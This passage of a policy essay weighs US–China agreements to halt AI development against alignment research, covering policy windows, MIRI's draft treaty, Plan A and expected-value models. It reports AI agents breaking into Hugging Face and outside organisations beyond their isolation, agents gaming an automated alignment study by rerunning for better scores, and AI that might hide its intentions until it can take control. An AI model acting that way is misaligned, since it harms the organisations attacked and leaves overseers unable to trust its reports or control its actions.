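The evidence so far is mixed. Hassabis's answer in Davos and Johnson's objection to a moratorium fit the self-fulfilling account, while Trump's reasons in September fit the sceptic's. Politicians' response to public demand currently supports the sceptic's account too, though a few months is a short time to change a government's policy.

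The most informative evidence would be one government's response to a credible offer from the other, but neither has made one. Washington or Beijing could say which training runs it would stop if the other stopped the same ones and admitted inspectors. If the terms were fair, a refusal would make the sceptic's forecast much more convincing. The 1946 Baruch Plan was lopsided, so its failure revealed little about whether Moscow would have accepted an equal bargain.

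## Preparing agreements before a crisis

Even if sceptics are right about today's politics, they still have a reason to work on an agreement. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is asking for a pause, but a government that changes its mind in a crisis may have only months to act, and it would need a plan that has already been written. MIRI's researchers give this reason for publishing *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they don't expect governments to sign soon.

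### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of sudden policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). After 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, he found that problems, policies and politics develop largely separately. Problems gain and lose attention, often because of a disaster. Specialists spend years refining policies, most of which are never adopted. Politics shifts with elections and the public mood.

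A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or politics changes. It usually closes soon afterwards, because attention moves on, politicians feel they have done something, or nobody has a workable proposal. An AI pause would therefore need several things to happen in a short time:

1. An event convinces officials that developers can't control their AI. If officials conclude instead that one company had poor security, or that China is ahead, they will look for other remedies.
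2. Specialists already have a proposal that officials can understand, afford and check.
3. Leaders stand to gain from acting, perhaps because voters are frightened or a new president wants to break with the last one.
4. Somebody the leaders trust brings them the proposal before attention fades.

Kingdon studied policymaking within one country, but an agreement between rivals needs a policy window to be open in both countries at once. If each window were open a fifth of the time, independently of the other, both would be open only 4% of the time. An event that frightened both governments would make this overlap much more likely.

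### What earlier crises produced

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which was working by the end of August. The United States had asked for faster communication before the crisis, in its disarmament proposals of April 1962.

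The crisis also helped produce a real limit on nuclear testing. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The treaty the three countries signed a year later closely resembled that draft, which helps explain why the final talks took less than two weeks.

Preparation made an even clearer difference after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. After an American reactor accident in 1979, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written guidelines on what countries should tell each other after such an accident, but governments had been unwilling to make them binding. In the summer of 1986 negotiators turned those guidelines into a draft convention in about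 four weeks. Governments adopted it in September, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

The hotline and the Chernobyl convention required governments to communicate, which is much easier than stopping something they want to do. A convention on running reactors safely did not take effect until 1996, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and imposes no penalties. Even the test ban left its members free to continue testing underground.

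Other shocks have intensified arms races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the government's scientific committee. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led Americans to fear a "missile gap" and sharply increase spending. Even the missile crisis had this effect to some extent, because Soviet leaders, after being forced to back down, built enough missiles to match the Americans.

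A crisis can also produce hasty laws. The USA PATRIOT Act widened the American government's surveillance powers 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It included powers that officials had sought for years and Congress had refused. People with a draft ready have an advantage in a crisis, whatever the draft is for, so advocates of an AI agreement should expect competition from people who want to use the same crisis to speed up the AI race.

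These cases show that work done before a crisis can speed up an agreement. They aren't a representative sample of crises, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis leads to an agreement.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's November 2025 draft would start with the United States and China as the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto a decision. The drafters expect the two countries to bring in nearly every other country through benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and through sanctions where necessary. A technical body would run the system and, in an emergency, could tighten the limits for thirty days without the council's approval.

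The draft would let people own as many as 16 H100 chips without monitoring, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of 16 would take to reach each limit if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Amount of training | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days |
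| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned | 6 months |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | 5 years |

The ban on large new models is therefore hard to break with unmonitored chips, but the limit on improving existing models is much easier. Both are strict by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have prohibited it.

Any training run that needed approval would require written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, even if an American or Chinese company was training a medium-sized model in its own country. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would look for prohibited research using intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.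 The drafters think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

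The drafters also describe a staged version, which starts with confidence-building and transparency and adds restrictions as political will grows. This is probably more useful in a crisis than the full treaty, because leaders could adopt the parts they were ready for. The limits would also have to fall regularly as algorithms improve.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released a rival proposal on 9 July 2026, reported that day in Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Gan gives the main dates, and *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* sets out the order of the steps:

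1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They declare their compute and stop all new training runs while they negotiate the details.
2. Training resumes in audited data centres, where companies must reveal their methods. They don't publish the finished models, which a secret project could use.
3. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same speed.
4. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause and use those systems for alignment research.
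5. They restart in 2040. If alignment remained unsolved, the plan would allow the pause to continue.

MIRI's draft would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, whereas Plan A would stop it once AI could. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run total halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and would rather make safety progress while the deal lasts. MIRI's draft is the better choice if the deal would be stable or if expert-level AI is too dangerous to build.

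Plan A also needs a way to undo the growth in compute that happens during the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare in August that ten times as much compute might make AI research three times as fast, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart at a much higher speed. In the scenario, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would destroy its machines before letting that happen. The blogger Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this arrangement could invite a surprise attack, or lead a government to destroy the data centres during a false alarm. This seems right, and Canada and Mongolia might not agree to host them.

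The plan relies on finding almost all existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, the group estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of them. The remaining 1.5% of today's frontier chips would be about 300,000, and the group calculates that a secret project using that share would need more than a decade to set off runaway AI progress. Published estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the project could match a frozen frontier in four years or less, so the group must be assuming that secret research would be much slower than open research, or that a project that matched the frontier would still be far from runaway progress.

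The group doesn't claim that governments are likely to agree. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

A bigger problem is that the agreement in Kokotajlo's scenario may come too late. In July his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before that agreement, and several of his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If these forecasts are right, governments would need to make a deal like Plan A one or two years earlier, under a president who has so far refused to slow AI down. Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its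 own companies first, so that it could invite China to match existing rules.

### Equipment, records and people

The text is the easiest part of an agreement to prepare. The Chernobyl negotiators finished theirs in weeks, but an AI agreement would also need equipment to check compliance, which takes longer to develop. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing this equipment, estimates that it would take one to two years. If the opportunity to reach an agreement lasted about six months, as it did after Chernobyl, it would end before the equipment was ready unless engineers had started well before the crisis.

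Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, and that the price of a new data centre would rise by perhaps 0.1–1%. Kokotajlo wants companies to develop kits that would let an existing data centre serve customers but not train models, and auditing tools that protect private data. Until those are ready, inspectors could count chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they could start immediately if governments let them in.

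Engineers can test equipment with the other side before there is a treaty. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the US government opposed a complete test ban. A similar trial for AI could put recorders from both countries in a small commercial data centre in a third country. The trial would cost little and would show whether false alarms are as serious a problem as some engineers fear.

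Chip records are the most urgent item because investigators may never be able to trace an unrecorded shipment. Governments could require manufacturers to keep sales and location records now, to enforce export controls, without deciding anything about a pause.

The last thing to prepare is a group of people who already know each other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) covers Track 2 talks, which involve only unofficial experts, and Track 1.5 talks, which officials join. These talks matter even more if Kokotajlo is right that a deal would resemble American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a treaty that the parties sign before going home. Governments would struggle to assemble such a group during a crisis.

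### The summer of 2026 as a trial

Two days after the AI Futures Project released Plan A, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

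This was close to the kind of warning advocates had been waiting for, and they had two detailed plans ready. The first strong reaction came from inside the industry. Employees called for the means to slow development, and company leaders later endorsed a slower pace.

Governments did much less. Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules in September. Ten weeks after the attack, he and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel, which was quicker than the agreement on the hotline. But they had already decided in May to start a dialogue, so the attack may not have been the cause. The understanding about military AI that Bessent described in November had little to do with the Hugging Face attack, and neither government had proposed a limit on AI development by the end of that month.

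In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the policies were present, but the political conditions were not. The attack killed nobody, and officials could see it as a failure of one company's security. An American company's agents had attacked another American company, so Beijing had less reason for alarm than if a Chinese hospital had lost power. The episode counts against the idea that a ready plan and a frightening incident are enough to make governments act, though it doesn't show what they would do after a disaster.

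It also revealed a gap in the preparations. Two months after agreeing to the incident channel, the governments still hadn't said publicly which incidents they would report. After Chernobyl, negotiators could start from existing guidelines on what to report. Advocates had written plans for halting superintelligence, but in September the governments could have used a short list of reportable incidents, with thresholds that both countries' engineers had already discussed.

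Slow disclosure made matters worse. In early August, Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare that OpenAI was releasing details of the attack a few at a time. The independent investigators published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. If the opportunity for agreement after an incident lasts only a few months, requiring companies to report incidents quickly would give governments more time to use it.

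### How much to prepare

One reason for doubt is that a clear warning may never come. AI that wanted to take control might hide its intentions until it could succeed, and Kokotajlo himself warns of failures that become obvious only when it is too late to correct them. The expected benefit of preparation is

*w* × *g* × *b*,

where *w* is the chance that a usable window opens, *g* is how much preparation raises the chance of an agreement if it does, and *b* is how much risk the agreement would remove. Suppose a programme of preparation would raise the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points, and the agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. The programme is then worth 0.4 points if a window is 20% likely and 0.04 points if it is 2% likely. Someone who thinks a warning very unlikely should therefore spend much less on work that is useless without one, such as refining the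 voting rules of a future council. But chip records and company incident reports would be worth having anyway, because they help with export controls and ordinary security.

Others expect a warning to come, but too late. If the first undeniable disaster comes from AI that already does most AI research, there may be a few months left to act, or none. In that case, how much governments have prepared matters less than how fast they could use it. Advocates should work first on the crudest measures, such as an order that switches off large training runs and a way for the rival to confirm the shutdown within days, and leave a five-year plan for raising capability ceilings until later. They should also try to get governments to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger those measures, since arguing about it could use up most of the time.

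The worry that a warning would strengthen the urge to win is harder to answer, because it applies to the preparations too. The AI Futures Project's own list of options includes a "Plan B", in which the United States slows China down against its will through measures ranging from stricter export controls to sabotage and military strikes. A detailed map of Chinese data centres would help military planners as much as it would help inspectors verify a pause. Without an agreement, a frightened president might use the map to carry out Plan B.

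This is a reason to prepare differently, and in some cases less. Published drafts and shared incident definitions give neither side much advantage. Location records are more dangerous, so each government could keep its own and agree beforehand on how to exchange them. Chinese specialists need to help write the proposals, because the Chinese government would distrust a finished American text. A crisis will also create an opportunity in Beijing only if someone there has a plan to offer.

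## Whether coordination and alignment are judged by the same standard

Work on treaties and chip registers takes people and money that could go to alignment research. Sceptics consider this a poor use of resources because they think an agreement is very unlikely. In her 2022 essay, Grace objected that the same people had never let long odds deter them from working on alignment.

### Grace's charge

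She told the history as a short comic dialogue. One group fears that AI might kill everyone, so it sets out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. Others call this extremely ambitious, and the group replies that the work is very important and its members are very smart. After a decade and a half they give up. Somebody then suggests stopping people from building dangerous AI, and the group answers that it may be arrogant, but it isn't delusional enough to try that.

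Grace complained that people applied different "standards of ambition" to the two problems. In technical alignment, she wrote, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", but when she brought up slowing AI down, people looked for reasons to dismiss it. She compared them to a friend who doesn't want to go to the beach and mentions a parcel due later, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing. She thought that if Yudkowsky had treated the obstacles to alignment this way in 2005, he would have gone home and there would be no AI safety community.

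Grace leaned towards trying to slow AI but had no strong view, and mainly wanted people to think about it before dismissing it. She didn't claim that coordination was easy or that it should come first. She found it far from obvious that slowing AI was much harder than the alternative, which was to take machines that could take over the world and design safe versions before anyone built dangerous ones. She based the charge on her own conversations and warned that other parts of the community might be different.

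Grace's description is probably out of date. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, cites a survey from that February in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance highest. The post itself argues for more advocacy. The survey doesn't show that the leaders expect a treaty, since those categories include domestic regulation, but they clearly weren't dismissing politics. Grace's logical point still applies to anyone who gives an agreement lower priority because they think it will probably fail, but doesn't do the same for alignment.

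### The same questions for both

| Question | Agreement between states | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is full success? | Very unlikely soon for a global halt; 5–20% for something like Plan A, by its authors' estimate | Unknown for superintelligence |
| What does added effort buy? | Perhaps nothing, if neither government is listening | Clear gains on known failures, unclear gains on the hardest ones |
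| Is partial success worth having? | Often, since even a short pause buys time | Yes for today's models, perhaps not for a superintelligence that is almost aligned |
| How good is the feedback? | Quick on meetings and signatures, very slow on treaties | Quick on benchmarks, absent for failures nobody has seen |
| How many people worked on it in 2025? | About 500 on all AI safety policy, 80 of them in advocacy groups | About 600 on all technical AI safety |
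| What if time is short? | Only crude measures could be ready | Only research that is nearly finished, or that AI can speed up, could be ready |

Partial success is more clearly valuable in coordination than in alignment. Grace notes that a year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, so it could matter a lot even if people used only a tiny fraction of them well. Governments and public opinion can also change in a year. In alignment, getting a chatbot to deceive its users half as often is an improvement, but a superintelligence that tried to seize power only rarely might need to succeed just once.

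Grace also argues that people need much less understanding to obstruct something than to make it work, so even ignorant regulation would probably slow AI down. Alignment researchers don't have that margin for error, because they have to make something work. But the argument applies better to domestic rules than to an agreement between rivals, because a badly designed treaty might slow only the country that complied.

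The headcounts come from a rough tally of organisations, which probably misses many academics and people whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety. A similar tally in 2022 found about 300 people in technical work and 100 in everything else, so policy has been catching up. But few people work on campaigns, and not all of those campaigns seek a treaty.

Technical work isn't crowded either. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Dickens (2026) estimates in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. He also puts the probability of human extinction on the present path at 25% or more.

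Dickens thinks short timelines favour advocacy that gets results quickly over research that takes years. That argument would be much weaker if AI agents could do years of alignment research in weeks.

### Alignment methods need adopting

Sceptics prefer alignment partly because it doesn't depend on a deal. Alignment research can proceed without one, but getting its results used depends more on one. If one laboratory learned how to make superintelligence safe and a competitor ignored the discovery, the competitor's AI would be as dangerous as before. Dickens argued similarly in a 2025 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that technical research, like policy research, reduces risk only if governments also act.

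Suppose there are five leading developers and each is 90% likely to adopt a method, independently of the others. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a 90% chance that all five adopt it, each would have to be about 98% likely to do so.

Developers can adopt an alignment method much more easily when it adds little expense or delay and barely reduces the model's capability. Customers don't want an AI that deceives them, so a developer has its own reasons to use such a method if it prevents deception. But a method might add six months of testing to every release or make the model noticeably less capable. A developer that adopted it alone could fall behind, and would want assurance that its rivals were adopting it too. Between American and Chinese developers, that assurance would require much the same inspections and trust as an agreement to slow down AI development.

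A sceptic can fairly reply that incomplete adoption still helps. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, a country's rival puts everything into capabilities, and only half of the country's safety work carries over to the rival. The country still does best to put everything into safety, even though this leaves it no chance of finishing first, because its work gets the likely winner halfway to full safety. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but this one shows how alignment research could help without any agreement.

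Another possible reply is that the first safe superintelligence could prevent anyone from building an unsafe one, so nobody else would need to adopt anything. But one company or government would then control everyone else's AI development. This plan is at least as ambitious as a treaty, and it would concentrate power in the way critics of a pause fear.

### Reasons to treat them differently

Many people who worry about AI are machine-learning researchers, and a good researcher may be a terrible lobbyist. That is a sound reason for such a person to work on alignment, but a weak one for a foundation, which can hire lawyers and former diplomats, or for a student who hasn't chosen a subject. Grace complains that people ask what "we" should do when they mean only the AI safety community or the United States, although many others could act.

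She also suspects that people favor alignment over coordination for some less respectable reasons. Working out how minds work is fascinating, and asking other people to stop their projects feels hostile. Neither feeling is evidence of which kind of work reduces more risk.

The sceptic has a stronger point about consent. An alignment team that makes its own company's models safer has achieved something whatever other countries do, but people negotiating a limit on AI development may work for ten years and achieve nothing if one government refuses.

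Alignment researchers can also often tell within hours whether an idea has worked.

### The automated alignment study

The best recent evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion).

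1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents proposed training methods and described each one in writing before seeing any results. They shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard.
3. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
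5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualified the method if the model's general abilities had fallen significantly.

Methods were scored on how much they closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

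Twenty-eight researchers with experience in technical safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for the task. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six researchers averaged 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

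In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles a plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was training (156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capability index), so the result provides little evidence about aligning a superintelligence.

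The study has other important limits:

- The agents could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. New or very rare failures have no benchmark.
- Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.
- The check on general abilities was loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, and the check would have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.
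- The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by running the same model again and hoping for a better score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a more determined cheat might tamper with the tests.

Alignment measurements can also fall short outside the study. Anthropic wrote in September, after its models' security incidents, that its pre-release audits had not indicated such severe misalignment.

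### Measuring progress in politics

Campaigners can also measure their progress. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that ControlAI cold-emailed British legislators and got 60 meetings, and that 20 of the legislators signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2026, *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) put the totals at more than 150 lawmakers briefed and 112 supporting the campaign. These are the campaigners' own figures, and signatures are still far from a treaty, just as good benchmark scores are far from a safe superintelligence.

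Alignment researchers still get better feedback than people working on coordination. They can train the same model with and without a new method and compare the results. ControlAI can't observe how a year of British politics would have gone without its emails, and campaigners have even fewer chances to experiment in Washington and Beijing. If countries did reach an agreement, nobody could be sure which campaign had helped.

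Better feedback makes progress easier to see, but it can also lead people to work on the problems that are easiest to measure. A funder who compares alignment's benchmark scores with the absence of a treaty is comparing an intermediate result with a final one. Alignment research has not reached its final result either, since no one has built a safe superintelligence.

### Cheap AI researchers

The August study supports the technical half of Carlsmith's point that AI labour would probably help alignment more than it would help politics. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

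This is a good reason to expect faster progress in alignment, but a weaker reason for one more person to join the field. If AI can do most of the research for $4 an hour, an extra human researcher may add little, but someone whom ministers trust may still be hard to replace. People still have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the results, so for now AI probably reduces the value of an extra researcher only modestly.

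AI labour could also help with the technical parts of an agreement. Carlsmith mentions tools for monitoring compute, which are among the slowest things for negotiators to prepare. But the same labour can speed up capabilities research, perhaps more than it speeds up alignment research. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make them slow to study. If they are right, automating research would make a slowdown more valuable.

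### What one more point is worth

In an invented example, an agreement has a 5% chance of coming about. The chance of a good outcome is 90% with an agreement and 60% without one. If *c* is the chance of an agreement, *A* the chance of a good outcome with it and *B* the chance without it, the overall chance of a good outcome is

*cA* + (1 − *c*)*B* = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 61.5%.

Raising the chance of an agreement from 5% to 6% adds *A* − *B* = 0.3 percentage points. Raising the chance of alignment success without an agreement from 60% to 61% adds 1 − *c* = 0.95 percentage points. The second increase is therefore worth about 3.2 times as much as the first.

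The low chance of an agreement isn't enough to decide which to pursue first, because raising that chance by a point is worth *A* − *B*, which doesn't depend on *c*. If the chance of an agreement were 50%, another point would still add 0.3, and another point of alignment success would add 0.5. The choice also depends on what each point costs. With the original numbers, money does more good when spent on an agreement if it buys more than 3.2 times as many points as it would if spent on alignment.

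The next table keeps the chance of an agreement at 5% and varies the other values. The last column shows how many percentage points of the chance of an agreement are worth one percentage point of the chance of alignment success.

| View | Good outcome with agreement | Good outcome without | Gain from one more point of agreement | Points of agreement worth one of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 3.2 |
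| Alignment will probably work anyway | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 19 |
| Alignment is hard, and time helps somewhat | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Alignment is hard, and time helps a lot | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Alignment is hard, and time barely helps | 15% | 10% | 0.05 | 19 |

Pessimism about alignment is therefore not enough to make an agreement the better investment. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless even with extra time values a pause no more than an optimist does, unless they want the pause to be permanent. An agreement is most valuable to people who think alignment is hard but largely solvable with more time.

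Costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose ten million dollars raises either the chance of an agreement by one point or the chance of alignment success by half a point. In the original example, the money adds 0.3 points overall if spent on an agreement and 0.475 if spent on alignment. For someone who thinks time helps a lot, spending on an agreement adds more, 0.8 points compared with 0.475. A pessimist may also expect alignment to be expensive. If the money raised the chance of alignment success by only a tenth of a point, it would add 0.095 points overall, and spending on an agreement would add more in three of the five rows.

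Nobody knows how many points an extra person would add in either field, but the headcounts allow a rough estimate. Suppose that doubling the number of people adds the same number of points in both fields, whatever their size, so each newcomer adds less as a field grows. An extra person then adds 7.5 times as many points in advocacy, with 80 people, as in alignment, with 600. That is more than the 3.2 needed in the original example, so the extra person should go into advocacy. But if we count all 500 people in policy, the ratio is only 1.2, and the person should go into alignment. The result depends on which policy staff are working towards an agreement, and on whether doubling their number would influence two governments at all.

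The model separates the two kinds of work too sharply. Alignment research would usually also raise the chance of success with an agreement, so a point of progress might be worth a full point instead of 0.95. Most of the value of a pause comes from the safety research people do during it. If nobody is ready to use the time, *A* will be close to *B* and the pause will hardly matter.

### From "hard" to "not first"

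A project's difficulty is some evidence that more effort won't help. If many capable people have spent years on a problem and got nowhere, one more person probably won't solve it. But few people have spent years seeking a limit on AI development. Far more person-years have gone into alignment without producing a method that anyone would trust for superintelligence, so a consistent sceptic should worry more about diminishing returns there.

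Carlsmith points out that showing one project is unlikely to work does not show that another helps more. To show that alignment work helps more, the sceptic can use the arguments about skills, consent and feedback, and perhaps evidence that governments ignore campaigners. Those arguments could justify spending most of the next grant on alignment, but the claim that a treaty is too hard is not enough on its own.

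Some advocates of a ban make the opposite mistake, treating the difficulty of alignment as decisive and the difficulty of a decades-long halt as a challenge. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares think humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work, and he doubts that a halt could last that long.

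Carlsmith wants serious effort on both coordination and alignment. He thinks many forms of restraint, including some of the most ambitious, are feasible and valuable enough to be worth pursuing. He also thinks alignment research improves humanity's chances in some realistic futures, with and without restraint. He grants that someone highly confident that only a ban lasting decades could save humanity should concentrate on getting one, but he doesn't think that confidence is justified. A sceptic who wants to drop work on agreements altogether would need to be about as confident that such work can't change what governments do.
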